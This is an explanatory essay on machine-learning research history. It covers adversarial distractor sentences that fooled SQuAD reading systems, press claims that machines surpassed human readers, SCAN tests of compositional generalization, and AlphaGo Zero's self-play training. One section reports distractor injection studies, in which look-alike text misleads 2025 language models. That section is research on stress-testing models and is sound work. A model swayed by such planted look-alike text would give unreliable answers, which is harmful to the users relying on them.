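Ordinary SQuAD paragraphs did little to train the systems to do more than match words. If a paragraph contains only one sentence that resembles the question, finding that sentence is enough. Perhaps the systems could have learned to check the details if their training had required it.

Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the training paragraphs, using the first three steps of AddSent, and retrained BiDAF from scratch. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and it lost less than a point on the original paragraphs. They then changed the attack slightly, putting the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained network scored 39.2, hardly better than the 34.3 of a network trained without distractors. It had probably learned to ignore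 the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

Jo and Bengio's experiment with filtered pictures lacked this check, a test on an alteration kept out of training. BiDAF's training had fixed only its handling of the kind of distractor it was trained on. But those distractors varied little: they always came last and drew on a short list of fake answers. Other researchers later obtained better robustness with more varied distractors, according to Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*.

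### "Machines surpass humans"

Scores on the unaltered test kept rising. In January 2018 Alibaba announced that its system had scored 82.44 on SQuAD, just above the human score of 82.304. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported that score and Microsoft's 82.650. In *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published by Alibaba's news service Alizila, the company's chief scientist for language processing called the result a milestone at which "machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

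These figures are exact-match scores. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives both human scores on SQuAD, 82.304 for exact match and 91.221 for F1. They differ because people often chose an answer that overlapped with the reference answer but was a word or two longer or shorter. A system that trains on more than 80,000 of the workers' answers can learn where they usually began and ended a span, which a person who has just started the task can't do. Microsoft's lead was also only about 35 questions in 10,000.

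Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) explained that the human score on SQuAD was a poor measure of how well people can read. The dataset's creators had compared several workers' answers in order to find badly worded questions. On one question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, one worker chose "Edinburgh" and two chose "Scottish Parliament building", and the disagreement lowered the human score. Workers were advised to spend 24 seconds on each question and were paid about six cents for it. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. *NewsQA* (2016), the paper introducing a rival dataset, put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7, while SQuAD's creators had measured 90.5. Measured against the lower figure, the best system of mid-2017 had already overtaken people.

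Marcus warned of misleading reports. The Next Web quoted his view that SQuAD shows machines can highlight relevant passages. This describes the task fairly, since the answer always appears word for word in the paragraph. Full Fact compared the task to a single cut and paste.

Still, the scores were a real advance. In under two years, computers had become much better at finding the right phrase in a document, which is useful in itself. Jia and Liang had found a serious weakness in the systems of 2017, but scores on the original test kept rising over the next year, so the weakness was not a sign that they would soon stall.

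### Pretrained models on altered paragraphs

SQuAD's creators responded to the weakness with a harder test, SQuAD 2.0, which adds 50,000 questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. A system has to recognize these questions and abstain. Gradient Flow's *An intuitive overview of recent advances in automated reading comprehension, Part I* illustrates the problem with a text in German. A reader who knows no German can spot three years in it, and so has a one-in-three chance of guessing the answer to a question that begins "What year".

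In 2018 several groups began to train whole networks to predict text before training them on a particular task, a step called pretraining. The best known of these models was Google's BERT. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* described how pretraining gives a network richer knowledge of syntax and context, but also quoted the linguist Tal Linzen, who wondered whether such models were just "picking up weird tricks that happen to work".

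Zhou and colleagues tested BERT and two older designs on altered SQuAD examples, taken partly from AddSent and partly from SQuAD 2.0. Because of this mixture, the scores aren't directly comparable with Jia and Liang's, but the three systems can be compared with one another. R-Net, an older network, fell from 74.9 to 37.9 F1, while BERT fell from 82.7 to 48.8. Pretraining had therefore raised the score on altered examples by about 11 points, but BERT still lost 33.9 points, only slightly less than R-Net's 37.0.

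Training on altered examples again raised BERT's score on them, to 84.1 when the training set also included paraphrases, which change the wording but not the meaning. When Zhou and colleagues left the paraphrases out of the training set, BERT scored only 26.4 on paraphrases, compared with 73.1 for a BERT trained on ordinary examples alone. Training against overstability had made BERT oversensitive, apparently by teaching it to treat any change of wording as a change of meaning.

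To fix this, they added knowledge from dictionaries of synonyms and related concepts, and penalized answers from sentences whose names or key words conflicted with the question. This raised the paraphrase score from 26.4 to 66.1, still below ordinary BERT's score.

### Distractors in tests of current language models

Language models now routinely encounter irrelevant text, because they answer questions using web pages, earlier conversations and the output of other programs. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distractor to the questions in eleven existing tests: a random document, a random chat history, or a text written by another language model to resemble the question. They tested models from 2025. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. MultihopRAG and Musique require a model to combine facts from several passages,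 and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Test | Model | No distractor | Random document | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| MultihopRAG | gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| Musique | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Musique | gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
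| AIME 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The weakness has shrunk in some cases but persists in others. Irrelevant documents lowered Gemini's scores on the two reading tests by only two or three points, whereas in 2017 a few common words could lower a system's score by 30. Look-alike text still lowered Gemini's scores by about 50 points. These tests are much harder than SQuAD, where the answer sits in a single paragraph, so the weakness now appears on more demanding tasks. On AIME, look-alike text made Gemini miss only about one more problem in 30, but DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 76.0 to 41.4.

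The weakness is probably not a fixed limit of the method, because some models are affected much less than others. On MultihopRAG, the look-alike texts lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by fewer than 5 points and Gemini's by 51. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed the most accurate on every task, while another model's accuracy fell almost to zero on one task. Newer models may do even better.

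Some of the largest losses may also overstate the problem. Jia and Liang's workers discarded sentences that conflicted with the correct answer. The filter that Lee and colleagues describe was instead meant to remove distractors that helped with the question. If a look-alike text states a false answer outright, the model has to choose between two conflicting documents, and a careful person with only those documents might also choose wrongly.

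More computation while answering did not solve the problem. Lee and colleagues found that when distractors were present, accuracy fell as the models' written reasoning grew longer. This may be partly because models write more on hard questions. Tools such as document search improved results on clean questions but worsened them on noisy ones, apparently because the models relied on whatever the tools returned.

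The effect of training depended on the method and the model. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions with distractors and measured its average score on the eleven tests with look-alike texts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score from 24.6 to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. Training the model to imitate worked examples instead lowered its score to 16.7, but raised that of another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, from 6.3 to 14.7. The researchers had generated the look-alike texts for training and testing by the same procedure, so the result doesn't show whether the model would resist an unfamiliar kind of distractor. BiDAF had failed to do so when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence and changed the names.

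## The SCAN experiments on combining known words

SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so it is hard to know which combinations of words were already in a system's training data. Lake and Baroni (2018) avoided this problem in *Generalization without Systematicity*, first posted in autumn 2017, by using an artificial language small enough to list in full. This let them choose which combinations to include in a network's training data and which to keep for the test.

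### "Dax" and Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Lake and Baroni illustrate systematic compositionality with an invented verb, "dax". A person who knows what "dax" means can also understand "dax twice and then dax again", because "twice" means the same thing with every verb.

Whether neural networks can do this was an old question. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were implausible models of the mind because they lacked this ability. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) explain the argument in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. Nearly everyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and the same holds for other relations. Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that this is because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, each of which contributes roughly the same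 meaning wherever it occurs. A system without such parts might learn one sentence but be unable to understand the other. They challenged supporters of neural networks to explain how this systematic ability could arise without operations on structured symbols.

Some critics replied that people are less rule-like than Fodor and Pylyshyn thought, and others that more sophisticated networks would do better than simple ones. Researchers had since tested networks for systematicity many times, with mixed results, but Lake and Baroni believed they were the first to test the kind of network that led machine translation in 2017.

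### A language of 20,910 commands

The SCAN language has 13 words and describes the movements of an imaginary agent. The network reads a command and must write out the matching sequence of actions, using six kinds of action.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

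"Opposite" makes the agent turn twice before it acts, and "around" makes it turn four times, acting after each turn. "After" reverses the order of two phrases, so "walk after run" means RUN WALK.

The grammar permits 34 basic phrases. Four are the plain verbs "walk", "run", "look" and "jump". Each can also take "left" or "right", which together with "turn left" and "turn right" makes ten directed phrases. Each directed phrase can be plain or contain "opposite" or "around", which gives the other 30. Any of the 34 phrases can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102. Two of these can be joined by "and" or "after", so the total number of commands is 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910.

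Each network had an encoder, which read the command one word at a time and built up a vector representing the whole command, and a decoder, which then wrote the actions one at a time. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions, varying the kind of unit and the number of layers and units, and trained each from five random starting points. An answer counted as correct only if every action in it was right.

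### Random commands and longer ones

In the first experiment, the networks were trained on a random 80 percent of the commands and tested on the rest. The best one got 99.8 percent right. Its training data did not include "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", for example, but both halves of that command appeared there in other commands.

The networks also needed surprisingly few examples. When Lake and Baroni retrained one of the best versions on about 210 commands, or 1 percent of the language, it scored about 5 percent. It scored about 54 percent with 2 percent of the commands and about 93 percent with 4 percent. A network that had only stored its training examples could not have done this. But a random sample covers the language evenly, and even in the 2 percent sample, every test command without "and" or "after" also occurred in training, about eight times on average.

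The second experiment removed this even coverage. The networks trained on the 16,990 commands that require at most 22 actions and were tested on the 3,920 that require between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right, and nearly all its successes were on the shortest sequences. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to write the correct number of actions, its score rose to 60.2 percent, but it still got only 22.8 percent of the commands with 48 actions right.

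### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" did not

The third experiment came closest to the "dax" example. In training, the networks saw "jump" only as a command on its own, along with every command that did not contain it, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left and run twice". The test consisted of "jump twice" and all the other combinations with "jump". Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" until it made up about a tenth of the training, so the networks had plenty of practice with the word. They also ran the experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command.

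With "turn left", the best network got 90.3 percent of the new combinations right. With "jump", the best score was 1.2 percent.

The difference comes from how the actions appeared in the training answers. LTURN occurred throughout them, because commands such as "walk left" and "look around left" also require the agent to turn left. The decoder was therefore trained many times to produce LTURN before, after and between other actions. JUMP occurred only as the complete answer to "jump", so the decoder was never trained to produce it alongside other actions.

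The encoder's vector for "jump" was also isolated from those for other commands. Lake and Baroni measured the similarity between two commands' vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The vectors for "run" and "look" had a similarity of 0.73. The closest match for "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as a verb like the others, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not help it carry out "jump twice".

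Even in the successful "turn left" experiment, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the first command but not the second.

Lake and Baroni conceded that the pure form of the test might be too hard, since nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added a few combined "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 added, the best network scored 38.3 percent on the remaining "jump" commands. With 16 it scored 77.8 percent, and with 32 it scored 88.4 percent. The network did generalize, since the language has about 7,700 commands that contain "jump". But the gradual rise doesn't look like the discovery of a rule, because a learner that has worked out that "jump" behaves like "walk" should get almost everything right from then on.

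A small translation experiment suggested that the problem extended beyond SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English sentences and their French translations, plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", translated as "je suis daxiste". The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". It translated all eight correctly when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", a word that had occurred in 80 different constructions in training.

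### What Lake and Baroni concluded

Their diagnosis was that these networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data. One such rule would be

$$\text{translate}(x \text{ twice}) = \text{translate}(x)\;\text{translate}(x)$$

where *x* can be any command. A network that had learned this rule could insert "jump" as soon as it knew what "jump" meant. Lake and Baroni thought that the lack of such rules probably contributed to the huge amounts of data networks need, since a network that must see each word in dozens of settings needs many more sentences than one that can apply a rule.

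They proposed two main remedies. One was "learning to learn", in which a network trains on many small tasks with similar rules, so it has to discover what the tasks share. The other was to build more structure into the network, such as separate functions for words like "twice", or a memory that stores variables. They also warned that special tricks might solve SCAN but be of little use elsewhere.

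### Objections to the tests

The "jump" test requires a network both to learn a good vector for a new word and to combine words. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, separated these problems by using only words that the network had already learned well. When they left only the commands containing "jump around right" out of training, the network's accuracy on those commands was 98.43 percent. When they left out "around right" with every verb, its accuracy fell to 2.46 percent, although it had been trained on "around left", "walk right" and many other uses of each word. A person would notice that "right" mirrors "left" everywhere else. The network needed training examples of "around right", but examples with one verb were enough for it to handle the other verbs almost perfectly.

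In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection, that a network can solve much of SCAN by translating the command piece by piece, without using what it has already written. To test this, they removed the connections that feed the decoder its own previous output. One network without these connections still scored 100 percent on the random test and 90.8 percent on "turn left", where the complete version scored only 59.1 percent.

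They then reversed the task, calling it NACS, so that the network reads the actions and writes a command. The actions WALK RUN can become either "walk and run" or "run after walk", so after writing the first verb, the network must remember which one it was to choose between "and" and "after". The network with the cut connections fell to 51.2 percent on the random test and 16.9 percent on "turn left". A high score on SCAN is therefore weak evidence of systematic ability. This objection casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures, and the complete networks also did poorly on the hardest parts of NACS.

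Bastings and colleagues reduced one of the failures by training in small batches and stopping when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improved. A network trained this way translated 70.8 percent of the "daxy" sentences into French correctly, compared with one in eight for Lake and Baroni's network. Bastings and colleagues' best score on the pure "jump" test was 12.5 percent, which was ten times the original figure but still very low.

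The test with longer sequences had a flaw too. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, noticed that about 80 percent of its commands include a pattern that never occurs in training: a verb with "around", a direction and "thrice", as in "walk around left thrice". This phrase alone takes 24 actions, so the training limit of 22 actions excludes it. When the researchers raised the limit to 26 to include some examples in training, the standard network's score on the remaining longer commands rose from 16 to 61 percent.

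So a poor score on this test is weaker evidence of a problem with length than it seems. It is still evidence of a lack of systematicity, since someone who knows "walk around left" and "thrice" can combine them. Newman and colleagues found another cause in the way networks learn to stop. A network normally learns to produce a marker at the end of each answer by tracking its position in the sequence, and this tracking goes wrong beyond the lengths it was trained on. With the original limit of 22 and the correct length supplied in the test, a network trained without the marker scored 61 percent, compared with 18 percent for one trained with it. The network trained without the marker is no use by itself, because it never stops. In German-to-English translation, leaving out the marker made little consistent difference.

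Later tests moved closer to natural language. The best known is COGS, published in 2020, in which a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. For example, a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence must then handle it as the object. Vegner and colleagues describe a revised version, ReCOGS, that changes how the formulas are written but not what they mean. The same kinds of network did much better on it, so some of the original failures were due to the notation.

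### Breaking commands into parts

The first striking success of a general language model on SCAN came without any training on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They put 14 example commands and their actions into the prompt, the text given to the model before it answers, and then gave it commands from the test with longer sequences. It got 16.7 percent right, less than the best small network of 2017 had scored, but that network had trained on nearly 17,000 examples.

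Adding explanations of how to work out each example, a method called chain-of-thought prompting, did not help. The score was 16.2 percent. The researchers then tried what they call least-to-most prompting, which has two stages:

1. The model reads eight examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones. Given "look around right thrice and walk", it should list "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk".
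2. The model works out the actions for each short command in turn, using the 14 examples. Each answer goes into the prompt for the next step.

The score rose to 99.7 percent. The model got only 13 of the test commands wrong, most of them because it treated "after" as "and". To save space, it wrote repeated actions in the notation of the programming language Python, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a separate program expanded them.

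Chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting used the same 14 examples, so the gain came from splitting the commands. The model evidently could carry out each step, but did not break the problem up unless shown how. How much of the credit belongs to the model is debatable. The researchers chose examples that covered the meaning of every kind of SCAN command, and they decided how to divide the commands. But the model itself split the thousands of test commands after seeing eight examples, which is a systematic use of a newly learned procedure.

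SCAN had been on the internet for years by then, so the answers might have been in the model's training data. But if the model had memorized them, it should have scored higher than 16.7 percent with the standard prompt.

The result depended on the model as well as the prompts. With the same method, an earlier version, code-davinci-001, scored 60.7 percent.

### Practice at learning new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried the first of their own remedies. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 1.4 million weights. They gave it 100,000 short episodes, each with its own randomly generated rules, whereas ordinary training would have used one language with fixed meanings. In each episode, the network read some examples and then answered new questions about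 that episode's language. Because the rules changed each time, memorizing a word's meaning was useless, and the network had to learn how to work out meanings from the examples.

They compared the network with 25 people on a language of this kind. "Dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" meant three red circles, because "fep" repeats the word before it three times, and "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one, because "kiki" swaps the words on either side of it. After 14 examples, people answered 80.7 percent of ten new questions correctly. The most systematic of the trained networks scored 82.4 percent when it sampled answers according to their estimated probabilities, and 100 percent when it always gave the most likely one. Neither people nor networks followed the rules perfectly, so the comparison also supports those who had thought Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated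 human systematicity.

The network also made mistakes similar to those people made. Both sometimes treated every word as if it stood for one circle. The similarity is partly a result of the network's training, in which Lake and Baroni had included such errors at roughly the human rate.

For SCAN itself, they shuffled the word meanings from one episode to the next. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for this network and for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training.

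| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| New verb "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| "Around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| "Opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Both networks were transformers, so the solution to the 2017 problem came from the new training. But the network trained this way still had an error rate of 100 percent on SCAN's longer sequences, and it also failed completely on COGS sentences with a new and more complex structure. Lake and Baroni concluded that such a network can handle a new task if it resembles the tasks it has practised, but that meta-learning alone will not enable it to handle other kinds of task. Distribution shift was still a problem, now with new kinds of task rather than new commands.

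The same approach has worked on at least one other problem. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network trained on many tasks could apply rules from a few examples to unfamiliar combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it did better when related examples were grouped together than when they were mixed.

### The effect of variety in the data

If the training procedure could make such a difference, perhaps the choice of training examples could as well. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, tested this with a version of SCAN that has eight verbs. Every command consisted of two phrases joined by "and" or "after", so it had two slots for verbs. One verb never occurred in a certain slot during training but always occurred there in the test. The researchers varied the mixture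 of verbs in the other slot and measured its variety by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

Here *p(v)* is the share of training commands that have verb *v* in that slot. *H* is 0 if the verb is always the same, 2 if four verbs are equally common, and 3 if all eight are.

All three standard designs, including the transformer, did badly when the entropy was low and became more accurate as it rose. At an entropy of 2, the transformer scored close to 100 percent when all eight verbs occurred in unequal proportions, and about 80 percent when only four occurred. Neither doubling the number of different examples from 3,000 to 6,000 at the same entropy nor making the network larger made much difference. A network with a built-in assumption that all verbs behave alike solved the task at every level of entropy.

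These results complicate the pessimists' premise that more data and computation will not supply what is missing. More varied data helped here without any new idea about networks, although more data of the same kind did not. Large collections of text tend to be more varied than small ones, so a developer who gathers more text may also get more variety. It is harder to say whether natural text is varied enough in the relevant ways. Wold and colleagues could measure entropy only because they had generated the language themselves.

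Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) added structure in a more modest way, with a smaller effect. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, they used a program to find recurring templates in the training commands, such as a phrase containing "opposite" and "twice" with gaps for the other words. A standard transformer trained on commands rewritten with these templates reached 47.8 percent on the "jump" test but only about 20 percent on "around right".

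### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Lake and Baroni wrote in 2023 that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, basing their case mainly on the network's behaviour. Vegner and colleagues object that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about what is inside a system, and that a system may do well on a test for other reasons, as the shortcuts in SCAN show. They allow that a network would overcome the challenge if it behaved systematically in a sound test without having systematic representations, because this would prove Fodor and Pylyshyn wrong about what systematic behaviour requires.

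The evidence from inside networks is mixed. Vegner and colleagues cite work that found vectors in large language models that link an object to its properties, which is a step towards telling who did what to whom. They also describe a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It became excellent at predicting the next turn, but its implied map of the city contained impossible roads, and it often failed to find a valid route when forced to make a detour. Another network held the right information in a form that researchers could read out but did not use it on unfamiliar problems, so finding a structure inside a network does not show that the network relies on it.

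An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to measure the connection directly. If a network represents "jump twice" systematically, it should be possible to calculate the vector for the phrase from the vectors for its parts. They train a small auxiliary function to do this and measure how far off it is:

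$$\text{HE} = \operatorname{average}\; d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\; \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)$$

Here *Φ* gives the network's vector for an expression, *e₁ ∘ e₂* is the combination of two expressions, the star is the auxiliary function and *d* is a measure of distance. In small transformers trained on a language like SCAN with meaningless words mixed in, this error accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on new combinations. Adding layers had little effect on the error or the accuracy. When An and Du trained networks to keep the error low, accuracy on new combinations improved, which suggests that the representations affect the behaviour. But they take a phrase's vector to be the average of its words' vectors, which is easy to calculate, so a low error may be weaker evidence of composition than the measure's name implies.

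None of these methods settles the question for the largest language models. Researchers can't tell whether a combination is new to a model unless they know what was in its training data, and for commercial models they usually don't. Lake and Baroni reported in 2023 that preliminary tests left systematicity "at the very least an open question" even for GPT-4.

### Was the 2017 diagnosis right?

Lake and Baroni's conclusion has held up well for networks with ordinary training. The transformer replaced the recurrent networks of 2017, but with ordinary training on SCAN it still failed on more than 99 percent of the new "jump" commands. Lake and Baroni had also written that the best networks lacked the ability to combine known words. That was no longer true of the "jump" test by 2022, when least-to-most prompting worked equally well on every division of SCAN into training and test commands.

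Learning to learn, one of the remedies Lake and Baroni proposed, worked almost exactly as they had hoped, within limits that they reported themselves. Their other idea was to put more structure into the network. Least-to-most prompting also added structure, but people supplied it in ordinary text to a model trained to predict text. Lake and Baroni had not proposed this, and it was possible only because someone had trained a very large model on a great deal of data.

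A forecaster who read the paper in 2017 and expected a slowdown would also have had to assume that a remedy would take a long time to find and that developers could not work around the weakness in the meantime. Finding a remedy took about five years, and neither solution replaced backpropagation. The paper's figures gave reason to doubt the second assumption, since 32 examples raised the score on "jump" from almost nothing to 88.4 percent. Internet text contains far more than 32 examples of a common word. The weakness matters most for new or rare words and procedures, such as the name of a product released last week, for which there may be only one example to learn from.

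## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games

The networks in the SQuAD and SCAN experiments learned from correct answers that people had supplied, either directly or through a grammar. In October 2017 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without such answers. It started with random moves, learned only by playing against itself, and after 40 days was stronger than any earlier Go program. This was strong evidence that deep networks could do more than fit human data.

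In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to work through them all.

### The training loop

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues skipped this stage. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which receives the current position and the last few moves and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, *p*, for the possible moves. The other is a value, *v*, which estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are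 useless.

The program improves on these outputs by looking ahead, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position, and at each step it picks the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here *P(a)* is the network's probability for the move, *N(a)* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N_total* is the total for all moves from the position, and *k* is a constant. *Q(a)* is the average of the network's value estimates for the positions reached in simulations that tried the move. The formula favours moves that have led to good positions, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it,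 and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

The share of simulations that start with each move gives a new set of probabilities, *π*. Suppose a position has only two legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. If the second move keeps leading to better positions, 1,200 of the search's 1,600 simulations might start with it, so *π* for that move is 75 percent. Training then moves the network's probability for that move from 20 percent towards 75.

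The whole loop works as follows:

1. The program plays a game against itself, searching before every move, and stores each position with its *π*.
2. The rules determine the winner. Each stored position gets a result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring *p* closer to *π* and *v* closer to *z*.
4. If the new network wins more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far, it takes over the job of generating games.

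The error that gradient descent reduces in step 3 is

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the network predicts the outcome of the game poorly, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term regularizes the network by keeping the weights *θ* small, and *λ* sets the strength of this regularization.

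The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. This gives the network a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and as the network improves, the search that relies on it improves too.

### Match results and rediscovered openings

In December 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They trained a separate network for each game. The table gives the results of 100-game matches from both papers.

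| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Won, drawn, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100, 0, 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89, 0, 11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
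| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | 60, 0, 40 |

AlphaGo Lee was the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games, had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Stockfish and Elmo were leading chess and shogi programs, respectively.

AlphaZero's training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips to generate the games. The two programs in the chess match also ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match is not an exact comparison. Still, AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better than Stockfish at choosing which positions to examine.

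The Go researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted the moves of human experts better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard sequences that Go players use in the corners. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also play often. It later dropped this sequence in favour of a variation that was new to human players. In chess, AlphaZero came to play each of the twelve most popular human openings frequently. In games against Stockfish that began with those openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24.

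AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, simple chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

### Why the results seemed to go beyond fitting human data

A network that copies human games has no obvious way to become much better than the people who played them. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit by learning without human games. In Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh took the result as a sign that systems learning from their own experience can far outperform those that rely on human expertise.

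The rediscoveries were also evidence, because a program that finds the same corner sequences as professionals without seeing their games has probably learned something about Go rather than the habits of Go players. At least in Go, the results also counted against the pessimists' premise that more data and computation would not supply what was missing. Self-play could produce as much data as computing power allowed, and a larger network with more training played better.

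But the network was still fitting patterns in games the program had played against itself. Strong opponents play roughly the kind of Go that occurs in self-play, so beating them is like scoring well on an ordinary test set. The matches did not show how the program would cope with a very different kind of opponent.

### Marcus on what DeepMind had built in

DeepMind's papers described the programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018) disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. Programmers had supplied the rules, the tree search and the convolutional layers, which let the network recognize a pattern anywhere on the board. They had also given AlphaGo Zero the symmetries of the Go board by training its network on rotated and mirrored copies of each position.

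Marcus admired the result but considered the program a hybrid of deep learning and older symbolic methods, much like the systems he had been recommending. An earlier DeepMind system had learned Atari video games without built-in rules or tree search. He suspected, without direct evidence, that DeepMind had tried that approach on Go and failed. He concluded that the program's strength came partly from its built-in structure, and that AI researchers should study which structures to build in. His candidates included representations of objects and causes.

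He is right that the slate was not blank, and the October paper lists the rules, the grid and the symmetries as built-in knowledge. The paper's ratings also support his point about the importance of search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185 with search, while its network alone scored 3,055. The symmetries were less important, since AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days without using them, though it needed about four times as many training games.

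But none of these built-in parts contains much information about how to play Go well. Earlier tree-search programs had the same rules and a good deal of handwritten Go expertise, but as Silver and colleagues point out, they reached only a strong amateur level. Most of the improvement since then must have come from what the networks learned.

Marcus's argument matters for forecasting mainly because he expected different kinds of task to each need their own built-in machinery. He thought that even a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more of it than either of DeepMind's systems had. In 2020 DeepMind's MuZero mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi with one method. AlphaZero had used the rules of each game to search, but MuZero learned its own model of each game and planned with that. MuZero still used tree search, so Marcus's case for that component stands, but it needed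 less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero.

### Perfect rules and unlimited practice

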